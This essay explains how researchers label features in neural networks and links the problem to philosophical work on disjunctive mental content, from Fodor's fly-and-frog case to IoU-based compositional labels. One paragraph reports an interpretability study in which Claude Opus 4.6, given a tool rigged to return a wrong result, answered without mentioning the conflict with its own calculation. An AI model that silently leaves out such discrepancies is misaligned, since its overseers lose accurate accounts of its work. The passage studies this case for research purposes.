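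Bolukbasi and colleagues studied neurons and directions rather than sparse-autoencoder features, which may well have more stable meanings. But conclusions about those features also depend on the data. Researchers call a feature dead if nothing in their dataset activates it, and in some sparse autoencoders for Google's model Gemma-2, up to 29 per cent of features are dead. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) took 1,850 supposedly dead features and wrote new prompts for each, using words that the feature makes the model more or less likely to produce. They activated 62 per cent of the features from the residual stream (the running vector that each layer reads and adds to) and 9.1 per cent of those from the neuron layers. For example, a line about choices and branching narratives activated a feature that promotes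 words about games and players. Many of the successful prompts were a single word, which is hardly normal text, so the features may still matter little in ordinary use. But they had seemed dead partly because the dataset lacked the inputs that activate them.

### What activates a feature and what it changes

Even with perfect data, a list of the inputs that activate a feature doesn't show how the feature affects the rest of the model. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The label "full stops" would score equally well whether the neuron helped the model start the next word with a capital letter or counted sentences.

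Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature whose most activating inputs are sentences about competition in business and finance. When they amplified it, the model wrote more about war. From both results, they suggest that the feature promotes the idea of war in social and commercial settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". Someone who saw only the inputs would probably have called it a business feature.

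To compare the two sides systematically, they made labels in three ways. One was the usual way, from activating inputs. Another worked out which words the feature promotes from its direction $\mathbf{v}_f$ alone:

$$\mathbf{w} = W_U\, \mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{v}_f).$$

At the end of its computation, the model uses the matrix $W_U$ to turn a vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. LayerNorm rescales the vector first, as it does in the model. The tokens with the highest numbers in $\mathbf{w}$ are the ones the feature promotes most directly. The third method was to set the feature to a high activation while the model processed 32 random prompts, and record which tokens' scores changed most. GPT-4o mini wrote a label from the evidence each method produced.

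They then tested every label in two ways. For the input test, a language model read the label and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the first five produced the higher average activation. For the output test, the researchers amplified the feature while the model under study continued open-ended prompts such as "I think", and did the same with two other features chosen at random. A judge model read the label and picked the set of continuations that best matched it, so a useless label would pass about a third of the time. The table gives the percentage of labels that passed for residual-stream features of Gemma-2 2B.

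| Evidence behind the label | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| activating inputs | 56.6 | 49.2 |
| tokens promoted by the direction | 50.1 | 56.5 |
| measured changes in token scores | 44.7 | 54.9 |
| all three combined | 66.6 | 64.9 |

Labels made from inputs were better at predicting inputs, and those made from outputs were better at predicting outputs. The advantage on outputs is less secure. It disappeared on GPT-2's residual-stream features, for example, where labels from activating inputs passed the output test 44.1 per cent of the time and the two kinds made from outputs passed 42.8 and 43.4 per cent. The researchers call the output test fairly noisy. Their output methods also cannot easily describe a feature that has no natural expression in words, such as one that tracks position in a text.

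The team compared the input label of 100 features with the output label, which is based on the tokens a feature directly promotes, considering only labels that passed both tests. In 41 per cent of cases the two were similar. In 23 per cent they described different aspects of the feature that made sense together, such as business and war, and in another 23 per cent the output label was a more general version of the input label. The remaining 13 per cent had no clear relation. Some of these labels may have passed by luck, since the odds of passing the output test by chance were one in three. But if even half of the differences are real, a feature often has two good labels that clearly differ in meaning.

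The frog's state raised much the same choice, since Egan connects *fly* with what normally produces the state and *frog food* with what it leads to. For networks, the choice often depends on the label's purpose. Someone looking for texts on a certain topic needs to know what activates a feature, while someone amplifying a feature to change what a model writes needs to know what the feature does. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that this kind of steering worked two to three times better once they had excluded features with low scores for their effect on the output. Labels based on inputs can be a poor guide to that effect. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite evidence that the neurons labelled in OpenAI's project lacked causal influence on the concepts named in their labels.

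### Names that belong to a prompt

Both kinds of label are supposed to cover a feature's behaviour in general. Anthropic's 2025 circuit-tracing work has the narrower aim of explaining how a model got from one particular prompt to its answer. *Circuit Tracing* trains a more interpretable component to imitate the model's multi-layer perceptrons, the blocks in each layer that contain its neurons, and puts it in their place to create a replacement model. It then traces the replacement model's computation on a prompt and draws it as an attribution graph, which links features to the later features they influence.

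An attribution graph can contain thousands of features even for a short prompt, according to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*. To make the graph readable, researchers group features with similar roles into supernodes and name each one for what it contributes. For example, a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas might go from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Suppose one feature active in the middle step responds to Texan place names in general, and another to Texan politics. A researcher explaining this answer can reasonably group both under "Texas", because both help to supply the missing state. If the prompt were about an election in Texas, the researcher might need to keep them separate.

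In the work on natural language autoencoders, some features had a role that went beyond their general label. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a code-running tool rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The attribution graph contained features for numbers ending in 91, active while Claude was still reading the problem, and a feature for numbers ending in 92, active on the tool's output. The researchers explained that Claude had worked out the answer in advance and relied on it more than on the tool. In that explanation, the "ends in 91" features carry Claude's own earlier answer. In a text about house numbers, the same features could carry an address, and "ends in 91" would still be a fair description of what activates them.

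Sorting features into such groups is slow, and researchers have begun to automate it. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* describes a simple method in which a language model groups features using their existing labels. On two-step questions about capitals, the method found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts. Probe prompting, the subject of the paper on crowded graphs, relies less on existing labels because experiments often have not confirmed the causal claims in them. It groups features by how they respond to a few extra prompts aimed at chosen concepts. According to *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, an online account of the method, the groups also reflect each feature's role within the graph. Both methods still depend on someone choosing a prompt to explain. The 97 per cent success rate has a clear meaning only because the researchers knew in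 advance that the questions had an intermediate step and counted finding it as success.

### Wrong labels and answers to other questions

A label can be wrong even though labels vary this much with data and purpose. When two labels conflict, the dispute may be factual, or the labels may be answers to different questions. There is a practical way to find out which.

Researchers can test each label by turning it into a prediction that specifies the inputs it covers and what will be measured. If "war" describes what the business feature does, amplifying the feature should produce more text about war. If "business competition" describes what activates the feature, its activations should be high on sentences about rival firms. Researchers should then check each prediction on new data of the kind it specifies. If the prediction is false, the label is wrong, however useful it would have been. If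 both labels pass, the next step is to look for an input on which they imply different results for the same measurement. If there is one, the labels compete, and the result will count against at least one of them. "War" and "business competition" lead to predictions about different measurements, so both can be right.

The labels "coffee" and "words beginning with *coff*" compete if both are meant to describe what activates a feature, since only the second covers "coffin". The possible labels for a well-known feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge compete in the same way. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that a feature that is active whenever the bridge comes up could just as well be labelled "bridge" or "famous landmark". Anthropic's researchers therefore checked other inputs and found that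 the feature reached its strongest activations only when the Golden Gate Bridge was present. That rules out the two broader labels as accounts of its strongest activations. The feature may still be weakly active on similar bridges, so researchers should specify whether weak activations count when they make a prediction. A researcher who cares about every activation might need a broader label than one who cares only about the strongest.

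The label "questions about the meaning of songs" is wrong for neuron 221 on English text in general, because the Wikipedia sentences that activate it most are not such questions. The label might still be right for the neuron's behaviour on Quora. One could test this by checking whether, in a new sample of Quora questions, those about songs become steadily more common as the activation rises. If they appear only among the few most activating sentences, they probably reflect a cluster at the edge of the data, and the label is wrong even for Quora.

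The order of the steps matters because a researcher who can change the range of inputs after seeing the results can keep almost any label by excluding the inputs where it fails. It is just as easy to widen the label to cover the failures. For example, the label "Questions about songs, sentences that open with a date, or people taking things out of bags and pockets" would fit neuron 221's top sentences in all three datasets, but few people would accept it as an account of what the neuron represents.

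## Disjunctive contents and why theorists avoid them

If the frog's state represented "fly or pellet", snapping at a pellet would not be a mistake. Hardly anyone believes the state represents this, but philosophers have struggled to explain why it doesn't. Scientists who assign contents have a more practical reason to avoid long lists, since lists make poor explanations. That reason may be enough for their purposes, though it doesn't show that every list is false.

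### How error disappears

The difficulty is sharpest for causal theories, which hold that a state gets its content from its causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* credits Jerry Fodor's 1984 paper *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* with its best-known statement, the disjunction problem. For the frog, the argument goes like this:

1. An internal state represents whatever causes it.
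2. Flies cause the state that makes the frog snap.
3. Pellets cause the same state, and nothing else does.
4. The state therefore represents "fly or pellet".
5. A state is in error only when something outside its content causes it.
6. Nothing outside "fly or pellet" causes this state, so it is never in error.

Finding a third cause would not help, because it would only be added to the disjunction. A few states that are never wrong might be tolerable, as Roche and Sober observe in *Disjunction and Distality*, but a theory that makes error impossible goes too far. The causal theorist therefore has to revise the first premise and hold that only some causes fix the content. It is hard to say which ones without assuming that the state already means something, and the theory is supposed to explain how states come to mean anything.

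The problem can arise without the word "or". Roche and Sober point out in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs* that "dark object" raises the same puzzle. The problem can also arise without error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes someone who hears "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" and thinks of a dog. The question caused the thought, and the person has made no mistake, but the thought is about dogs, not questions.

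In an early causal theory from 1977, Dennis Stampe suggested counting only the causes that operate under normal conditions as determining a state's content. In good light and at close range, people don't take foxes for dogs, so foxes are not part of the content. Fodor objected that this leaves "dog in good light at close range" as a possible content. He also asked why the state should still mean "dog" at dusk, when both dogs and foxes trigger it, instead of temporarily meaning "dog or fox".

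### Dretske's learning period and Fodor's dependent laws

Fred Dretske proposed in 1981 that a state acquires its content while the animal is learning. For example, a teacher shows a pupil dogs in good conditions and corrects the pupil's mistakes until one of the pupil's internal states responds to dogs. The content is then fixed, so if a fox triggers that state a week later, the pupil has mistaken the fox for a dog.

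Fodor replied that there is no clear moment when learning ends. A child learning a word uses it both correctly and incorrectly for a long time, and people go on learning all their lives. His more serious objection is that if a fox had wandered past just before the lessons ended, it would have set off the state as surely as the fox did a week later. So the pupil may just as well have learned "dog or fox". We could say that the teacher meant to teach "dog", but the teacher's intention already has content, and the theory wasn't supposed to rely on anything that does.

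Training a neural network removes only part of this difficulty. Engineers can record exactly when training stopped. But if the training pictures included dogs and no foxes, the network might have responded to a fox at the last step as it does afterwards. In that case, only the engineers' purpose makes "dog" the intended lesson.

Fodor's own solution, first published in 1987, compares the laws that connect a state with its causes. Foxes set off the dog state only because dogs do and foxes look like dogs. If dogs no longer set it off, foxes wouldn't either, but dogs would still set it off if someone learned to recognise foxes. Fodor calls this asymmetric dependence. On his theory, a state means "dog" if it is a law that dogs cause it, and every other cause depends on that law while the law doesn't depend on them.

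He adds that the dependence must hold at a single time, because a past dependence gives the wrong results. Pavlov's bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so earlier, but that doesn't make salivation a thought about food.

The theory handles the fox well, along with the question about Fido, which makes people think of dogs only because the state it sets off already responds to dogs. But it has trouble with a microelectrode, which could set off the same brain cells whether or not dogs ever did. Proximal causes are also a problem. Suppose that dogs affect the state only through one pattern on the retina. If dogs changed their appearance, they would stop setting off the state, but the pattern would still set it off. The law linking the pattern to the state is then more basic than the law linking dogs to it, so the theory implies that the state means the pattern.

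The main difficulty is explaining why foxes can cause the state only if dogs can. The state is a chemical event in the brain, and there is no obvious physical reason for this dependence. The natural answer, that the state means "dog" and people mistake foxes for dogs, assumes the content that the theory was meant to explain. A theorist could keep adding conditions until only dogs were left, but Egan warns that we would then wonder why such an elaborate relation should determine content at all.

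### What probabilities cannot settle

Roche and Sober examined theories they call purely probabilistic, which appeal to neither teachers nor laws and use only the candidate causes of a state and the probabilities that link them to it. Such a theory has to exclude both disjunctive contents, such as "fly or pellet", and proximal contents, such as a pattern on the retina. Roche and Sober found that measures that exclude one kind of content tend to fail to exclude the other.

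To see why, suppose that 100 flies and 100 pellets cross a frog's view, one at a time. The frog's state occurs exactly when one of three patterns falls on the retina, which happens for 90 of the flies and 30 of the pellets. Each pattern appears 40 times. Two natural scores for a candidate content are the share of the state's occurrences on which the candidate is present, $P(\text{candidate} \mid \text{state})$, and the share of the candidate's occurrences on which the state occurs, $P(\text{state} \mid \text{candidate})$.

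| Candidate content | $P(\text{candidate} \mid \text{state})$ | $P(\text{state} \mid \text{candidate})$ |
|---|---|---|
| fly | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| fly or pellet | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| one particular retinal pattern | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| any of the three retinal patterns | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If we choose by the share of the state's occurrences, "fly" beats any single retinal pattern but loses to "fly or pellet". This will always happen when pellets cause some of the occurrences, since a list covers everything that its members cover. If we choose by how reliably the candidate produces the state, "fly" beats "fly or pellet" and loses to the pattern. That is no accident either. Let $S$ be the state, $F$ a fly and $R$ its proximal cause, here any of the three patterns. If flies affect the state only through $R$, then

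$$P(S \mid F) = P(S \mid R)\,P(R \mid F) + P(S \mid \neg R)\,P(\neg R \mid F).$$

The right-hand side is an average of $P(S \mid R)$ and the lower $P(S \mid \neg R)$, so it is lower than $P(S \mid R)$ unless every fly produces the pattern. A list of retinal patterns, the worst candidate by ordinary standards, gets a perfect score both ways.

Roche and Sober examined eight theories, two of which proved equivalent. Some require a probability of 1, some an increase in probability, some the highest probability among the candidates, and some the largest increase. They then combined the theories' conditions with "and" or "or" to make 240 hybrids. None of the original theories or hybrids excluded both disjunctive and proximal contents. Replacing the probabilities with the correlation coefficient or a measure of mutual information didn't help.

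Roche and Sober did find one purely probabilistic theory that passes, which picks the candidate $X$ with the largest value of $P(X \mid S)^2 - P(X)^2$. But they see no good reason to square the probabilities, and the theory fails when both flies and pellets make the state more likely, as they do for a real frog. They think the approach deserves more work, but for now their result is a good reason for theorists to add something to the probabilities, such as a history, a function or a purpose.

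### Burge's appeal to the home environment

The philosopher Tyler Burge thinks that what a perceptual state represents depends partly on the perceptual system's history of dealing with its home environment, usually the one in which it evolved. In the frog's case, he uses findings from biology and psychology to rule out candidates such as fly parts and light rays, and thinks the frog may well represent a moving body of a certain size and shape.

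Altschul (2015), in *Burge on Perception and the Disjunction Problem*, defends Burge's theory but thinks that these findings leave the problem of error unsolved. A row of carefully placed stationary objects might look to a frog like one moving body. One could then say that the frog's state represents "moving body, or row of stationary bodies placed to look like one". The biological facts don't rule this out, because in a world without such rows the frog would do equally well with this content or with just "moving body". Altschul accepts that some disjunctive contents are benign. If a perceiver really doesn't discriminate between two things, its state may represent either. The objectionable ones do nothing for the animal except make its mistakes count as successes.

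Altschul's argument against disjunctive contents uses an example about lightness. A sharp jump in brightness on the retina usually comes from a change of colour or material, such as the rim of a puddle on a pavement. A fuzzy one usually comes from a shadow. The visual system relies on this regularity, so a spotlight with a very crisp rim can fool it. The example adds another world where light behaves differently, so that shadows have sharp edges and changes of material have fuzzy ones. Fred's ancestors evolved in our world, while the ancestors of his double, Twin Fred, evolved in the other. Someone secretly moves Twin Fred to our world, and both men look at the same sharp-rimmed puddle.

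On Burge's theory, Fred's state accurately represents a change of material, while Twin Fred's mistakenly represents a shadow on a uniform surface, because shadows produced the sharp edges where his visual system evolved. If each man's state instead represented everything that had ever caused it, both would represent "change of material or shadow", and both would be accurate. The disjunctive reading therefore conflicts with Burge's theory, which requires the two states to differ in content.

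Altschul is clear that this shows only an incompatibility. People who accept Burge's theory have a reason to reject error-proof lists. People who don't accept it can reply that the argument already favours the usual causes over the unusual ones, and that the disjunction problem is to justify that preference.

### EDGE and the retreat to the image

The problem of disjunctive contents also arises for theorists who are not looking for a general theory of content. In Marr's theory of vision, four kinds of change in a scene can produce the structure called EDGE: a change in depth, where one object stands in front of another; in surface orientation, where a wall meets a ceiling; in illumination, as at the border of a shadow; or in reflectance, the proportion of light that a surface sends back, as where ink has stained a page. A theorist could say that EDGE represents a disjunction of all four,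 just one of them, or simply an edge.

Egan's rule for such choices is that "candidates for content must be salient or tractable." A content is salient if the intended readers easily recognise it as relevant to the capacity being explained, and tractable if it is easy to state and to use in following the process. In a book about vision, "edge" is both, because readers know what edges are and can see why an animal would need to find them.

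Egan says that when the causes in the scene are "too disjunctive", the theorist may assign a proximal content instead. Her example is the zero-crossing, where the output of Marr's filter changes sign. It represents a discontinuity in the image, not what caused it in the world. This content is meant to help readers keep track of what the mechanism is doing at that point. Egan doesn't say how many causes are too many, and a fixed limit would make little sense because four familiar kinds of edge may be easier to handle than two obscure ones.

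In 1992 Egan was much less willing to say that early visual states represent features of the image. Marr had cautioned that the early elements of his theory, including those he called edges and bars, don't individually correlate with things like object boundaries. The philosopher Gabriel Segal noticed that they do correlate with features of the image, and concluded that they have a kind of content that depends only on what is inside the perceiver. Egan answered that neither this correlation nor anything else was a reason to say that they represent those features, and that the theory could treat them as uninterpreted structures. The first structure that might represent something in the scene was the raw primal sketch, which combines the output of several filters and does correlate with physical changes.

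Her two positions can be partly reconciled. Her main concern in 1992 was to show how a theory explains seeing, and a content about the image doesn't help with that. But it can help readers follow the intermediate stages, a purpose she stresses in the later papers. She never says that the correlation alone justifies the content.

Matthen, in *Representationalism Defended*, thinks that the retreat misreads Marr. On Matthen's reading, edges in the early stages are whatever in the scene causes sharp changes of luminance. That is "unified enough" for early vision, and later processing determines whether the cause was a boundary, a fold or something else. This content is about the world and doesn't have to list the possible causes. But it leaves hardly any way for early vision to be wrong, because any sharp change of luminance that arrives from the scene has a cause in the scene. A content about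 the image has the same drawback. In both cases the state is wrong only if the mechanism misfires, and any mistake about what is in the scene has to come later.

The list of four raises a similar problem for Egan's example of error, a shadow taken for an edge in dim light. The border of a shadow is a change in illumination, which is on her list. If EDGE represents any of the four changes, the visual system has made no mistake. Her example works only if "edge" has the narrower meaning of an object's boundary, and in one paper she does put "edge" in brackets after "object boundary". So "edge" covers two contents, and whether the shadow counts as an error depends on which one the theorist means.

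### Whether a list is a list depends on the words

"Edge" looks like a simple content because English has a word for it. Without the word, a vision scientist would have to list the four kinds of change each time, and the same content would look disjunctive. Similarly, jewellers use the one word "jade" for two minerals that a mineralogist would list separately, jadeite and nephrite. People once had no way to tell them apart. This case is also a problem for Fodor's theory. If a person can't distinguish the minerals, there is no one-way dependence between jadeite's power to trigger the person's state and nephrite's, so the theory can't assign the state the content "jadeite", "nephrite" or even "jade".

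The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s how far this dependence on words extends. A thing is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before the year 2100, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, and a state that has responded to green things in every test has also responded to grue things in every test. "Grue" looks like a concealed list to someone who starts with the words "green" and "blue". But suppose a thing is "bleen" if it is blue and someone examines it before 2100, or if it is green and nobody does. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a list to define "green", because a green thing is either grue and examined before 2100 or bleen and not examined before then. The two definitions have the same form, so the form can't show which property is the simple one.

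Goodman's own answer was that we should prefer words with a long record of use in successful predictions, such as "green", to words without one, such as "grue". Egan's reliance on ordinary language to exclude the frog's stranger contents is similar, since it also appeals to words people already use.

A ban on disjunctive contents would therefore be easy to evade. A theorist could define a "flellet" as anything that is a fly or a pellet and say that the frog's state represents flellets. Egan's rule is harder to evade this way because it depends on whether a content helps readers, not on how it is worded. Learning that a frog detects flellets doesn't help readers understand the frog. They would have to look the word up and then work with the list anyway, so the new content is neither salient nor tractable.

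The rule can also yield different contents for different readers. Someone who studies lighting may find "change in illumination" as familiar as "edge" and much more useful. This is acceptable if a content is an aid to explanation, as Egan thinks it is, but it would be odd if the content were a fact about the state, because the state doesn't change with the reader. And since the rule is about ease of explanation, it can't by itself show that a clumsy list is false.

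### When a list is accurate

An animal could have a state with a disjunctive content, but such a state may serve it poorly. In their paper on false beliefs, Roche and Sober compare two imaginary frogs. The safe frog has one state for "fly or pellet", which is never wrong, and eats whatever triggers it. The risky frog has separate states for flies and pellets, eats only what it takes for a fly, and sometimes confuses the two. Suppose eating a fly gains 2 points, eating a pellet loses 3, and the risky frog misidentifies one in ten of each. Given 100 flies and 100 pellets, the safe frog eats them all and scores 200 − 300 = −100. The risky frog eats 90 flies and 10 pellets and scores 180 − 30 = 150. Natural selection can thus favour an animal whose states are sometimes wrong over one whose states never are.

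Which kind of frog one is looking at is partly a question for experiment. Roche and Sober assume, for the sake of argument, that a state means whatever makes it more likely to occur, and then compare models of what does. They score each model $M$ with the Akaike Information Criterion, a standard tool in statistics:

$$\text{AIC}(M) = \log P(\text{data} \mid f(M)) - k.$$

Here $f(M)$ is the model with its adjustable numbers set to best fit the data, and $k$ counts those numbers. Subtracting $k$ guards against overfitting. A curve with fifteen adjustable numbers can pass through any fifteen points, but it will often predict the sixteenth badly. A straight line that misses most of the points slightly may predict it better.

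The following scores are for two invented frogs, each tested with 100 flies, 100 pellets and 100 empty scenes. Each frog's state occurs for 90 flies and 2 empty scenes, but frog A's occurs for 4 pellets and frog B's for 88. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Model of what sets off the state | $k$ | Frog A | Frog B |
|---|---|---|---|
| flies only | 1 | −60.5 | −171.1 |
| flies or pellets, with equal effect | 1 | −149.1 | −80.1 |
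| flies and pellets, each with its own effect | 2 | −61.1 | −81.0 |

For frog A the best model is "flies only", which makes the four responses to pellets errors. For frog B it is "flies or pellets". The model that gives flies and pellets separate effects fits both frogs slightly better than its rivals, but not by enough to justify its extra parameter. The disjunctive model is not penalised for its "or". It treats flies and pellets as interchangeable, so it needs only one parameter, just as it would if a single word covered both. The method therefore penalises a list when its members have different effects, however many words it takes to write down.

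Roche and Sober apply the same method to proximal contents. Suppose ten retinal patterns can set off the state. A model with a separate effect for each pattern has ten adjustable numbers. In their example, this model makes the data nine times as probable as "flies only" does, but it still scores lower, at −10.1 against −3.3. If all ten patterns had the same effect, the retinal model would need just one adjustable number and would score higher than "flies only", at −1.1. Roche and Sober think separate effects are more realistic, because animals recognise an object despite large changes in its retinal image.

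The method estimates how well a model will predict new data, not how likely the model is to be true. Roche and Sober also leave open whether the number of adjustable quantities depends on the language used to write the model, so Goodman's problem may arise again. And the method can only compare causes that someone has tested. If nobody shows frog B a pellet, "flies only" and "flies or pellets" will fit the data equally well.

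Even a complete record of causes wouldn't settle every case, because what counts as an error also depends on the capacity being explained. A list seems to be accurate when the system treats its members alike and each member matters to that capacity. The four kinds of edge come close to meeting both conditions in early vision, where the same structure marks all of them and each is a real feature of the scene. If the capacity is feeding, "fly or pellet" meets only the first condition for frog B, and the list hides errors because pellets contribute nothing to feeding.

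The same two checks apply to a network feature that is active on both "coffee" and "coffin". Researchers could measure whether it is about equally active on the two words, and whether its activity helps the model predict the text that follows each. If it helps with both, "coffee or coffin" may be an awkward but accurate label, as such labels can be for neurons that serve several unrelated purposes. If its activity on "coffin" is weak and makes the predictions worse, "coffee" is the better label, because "coffee or coffin" would count an error as part of what the feature represents.

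## Scoring short labels against disjunctive ones

Testing whether the label "coffee or coffin" suits a feature requires an experiment on those two words. Nobody can design such an experiment for every feature, so researchers who label features in bulk rely on a numerical score. Most scores measure how well a label fits the feature's activations. A longer label can nearly always fit them better, so label length has to be limited in some other way, and in most studies the researchers have simply chosen the limit.

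### Intersection over union

A standard score for features of image networks comes from Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*. They counted the inputs that both fit a label and activate the feature, and divided by the number of inputs that do either. If $A$ is the set of inputs that activate the feature and $L$ the set that fit the label, the score is

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap L|}{|A \cup L|}.$$

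Intersection over union (IoU) compares the set of inputs that fit a label with the set that activates the feature. It is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. A label scores lower if it covers inputs that leave the feature inactive or misses inputs that activate it. Precision measures the first kind of error as the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the feature, and recall measures the second as the share of inputs activating the feature that fit the label.

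Bau and colleagues used single points in images as inputs. They assembled images annotated with the locations of nearly 1,200 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. They treated a feature as active at the 0.5 per cent of locations where its activation was highest. They then scored each concept by how well its area matched these locations, and kept the highest-scoring concept if its score was above 0.04.

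Bau and colleagues made part of the choice between specific and general labels before any scoring. A feature could only receive a label that was in the collection, and they had removed 29 words that they considered too general, such as "machine" for a car. The collection also limited how good the labels could be. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, human raters accepted 71 per cent of the program's labels, compared with 91 per cent of labels that other people had written. In the first layer, where the collection had few suitable words for what the features detect, the figures were 37 and 82 per cent. For one feature in a middle layer, the program chose "crosswalk" and a person chose "horizontal lines". The same pictures fit both labels, although "crosswalk" is a distal content and "horizontal lines" is close to a proximal one.

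The score seems to reflect something about the features themselves. When Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 features of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with random directions in the same space, the number of different concepts matched fell by 80 per cent. In BERT, by contrast, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that people saw patterns in random directions as often as in neurons. The two studies used very different networks and tests, and finding a theme in ten sentences is easier than matching a concept's location across a whole collection of images.

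### Labels built with "and", "or" and "not"

A single-concept label can be too narrow as well as too simple. Bau and colleagues' method labels one neuron in ResNet-18, another image classifier, "bullring", with a score of 0.05. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) allowed labels to combine several concepts with AND, OR and NOT. When labels could include up to ten concepts, the neuron's label became a list of eight kinds of sports ground and stadium, excluding football fields and railings, and its score rose to 0.17.

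Nobody can practically score every such formula. With 1,105 concepts and three ways of joining them, there are about 12 billion formulas of three concepts alone. Mu and Andreas used a shortcut called beam search:

1. Score every single concept and keep the best ten.
2. Join each of these ten to every other concept, using OR, AND or AND NOT.
3. Score the new formulas and keep the best ten.
4. Repeat until the formulas reach the maximum length, then choose the one with the highest score.

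The shortcut can miss the best formula, which may extend a pair ranked eleventh. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed an algorithm that always finds the best formula of the kind these searches allow. They found that when concepts overlapped in the images, 10 to 40 per cent of labels from beam search were not the best available. Some published labels therefore depend on the search method as well as the score.

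Mu and Andreas labelled the 512 neurons in ResNet-18's last convolutional layer. The average score rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten, and longer formulas added little. In a random sample of 128 neurons, they judged that 88 had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that 40 responded to at least some unrelated concepts.

The meaningful combinations were of three kinds. For 50 neurons, the label named clearly related things, such as different kinds of tower. For 28, the pictures had something in common that the words did not convey. One of these neurons had the label "cradle or autobus or fire escape" and seemed to detect vertical rails, which nobody had annotated. The other ten had labels that narrowed a concept, such as "water or river, but not blue".

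The vertical-rails label is a list only because the vocabulary had no term for vertical rails. The labels that list unrelated concepts are better candidates for real disjunctive contents. IoU cannot distinguish these cases, so Mu and Andreas had to look at the pictures.

Some of the added detail helped predict what the network would do. The neuron for water that isn't blue contributes to the classification "swimming hole". When Mu and Andreas made the water in a picture blue, the classification changed to "grotto", and the same edit worked on several other networks. This is better evidence for "but not blue" than a rise in IoU, because the search was bound to produce some rise.

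### When another disjunct raises the score

An invented example shows why. Suppose a feature is active on 100 inputs. The label "cat" fits 80 inputs, and the feature is active on 60 of them. The union contains 100 + 80 − 60 = 120 inputs, so the score is 60/120, or 0.50. The table compares three other labels.

| Label | Inputs it fits | Active among these | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
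| cat | 80 | 60 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| cat or car front | 120 | 90 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| cat or car front or fox | 124 | 94 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| animal or vehicle | 1,000 | 95 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.09 |

"Animal or vehicle" covers nearly all of the activations, but also 905 inputs that leave the feature inactive, and its score is very low. The score contains no such penalty for length. Suppose a new disjunct adds $h$ inputs that activate the feature and $m$ that do not. The intersection grows by $h$ and the union by $m$, so

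$$\frac{|A \cap L| + h}{|A \cup L| + m} > \frac{|A \cap L|}{|A \cup L|} \quad \text{whenever} \quad \frac{h}{m} > \text{IoU}.$$

Car fronts add 30 active inputs and 10 inactive ones, a ratio of 3, which is far above 0.50. Foxes add four active inputs and no inactive ones, so they would raise any score below 1. The condition is easy to meet when the current score is low. The average score for single concepts in ResNet-18 is 0.059, and at that level a disjunct raises the score even if it adds sixteen inactive inputs for every active one. A long list is therefore easiest to justify for the features that a short label describes worst.

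The foxes are also an example of the philosophers' disjunction problem. If the feature represents cats and car fronts, its activations on foxes are mistakes. Adding "or fox" to the label turns them into correct responses and raises the score.

One remedy is to subtract a penalty $c$, which the counts do not determine, for each disjunct after the first. "Cat or car front" then scores 0.69 − $c$, and the three-part label scores 0.72 − 2$c$. The three-part label scores highest if $c$ is below about 0.03, the two-part label if $c$ is between about 0.03 and 0.19, and plain "cat" if $c$ is higher.

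A maximum length is a crude version of such a penalty. Extra concepts carry no penalty up to the limit, and no label may exceed it. Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, showed how much the labels depend on the scoring rule. Their measure, detection accuracy, takes the images that contain what the label names and gives the share in which the neuron responds to it. This is close to precision, but it counts images instead of points. Three-concept labels did better than single concepts for 99.8 per cent of ResNet-18's neurons when judged by IoU, but for only 43 per cent when judged by detection accuracy.

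Makinwa and colleagues then used detection accuracy to choose the label length in two ways, on the same neurons and images. When they selected the candidate with the highest detection accuracy, 438 of the 512 neurons received a single concept, compared with 245 when they used detection accuracy only to decide when to stop adding concepts.

Makinwa and colleagues compared the rules by correlating a label's detection accuracy with the network's accuracy on images where the neuron was active and the label applied. The correlation was 0.53 with the stopping rule, 0.49 with a fixed length of three and 0.36 when detection accuracy selected the label. This favours the stopping rule over the other two, but Bau and colleagues' single concepts reached 0.58. A label that helps to predict the network's accuracy may not be the best description of what activates a neuron.

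Other scores need different limits. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) uses AUC, the chance that a feature is more active on a randomly chosen input that fits the label than on one that doesn't. A label can get a very high AUC by fitting only a few inputs, so the method lets the user set a minimum concept size as well as a maximum formula length. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) replaces the fixed list of concepts with one that the user picks and can revise after seeing the labels. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, warn that longer formulas raise IoU artificially, and recommend reporting several measures together. This shows the trade-off, but someone still has to decide how much each measure matters.

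### Several descriptions for one feature

La Rosa and colleagues also allowed a neuron more than one label. They divided its activations into ranges, from weak to strong, and found the best formula for each range. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) instead describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. In the invented example, "fox" could then have a small weight rather than being either fully in the label or left out.

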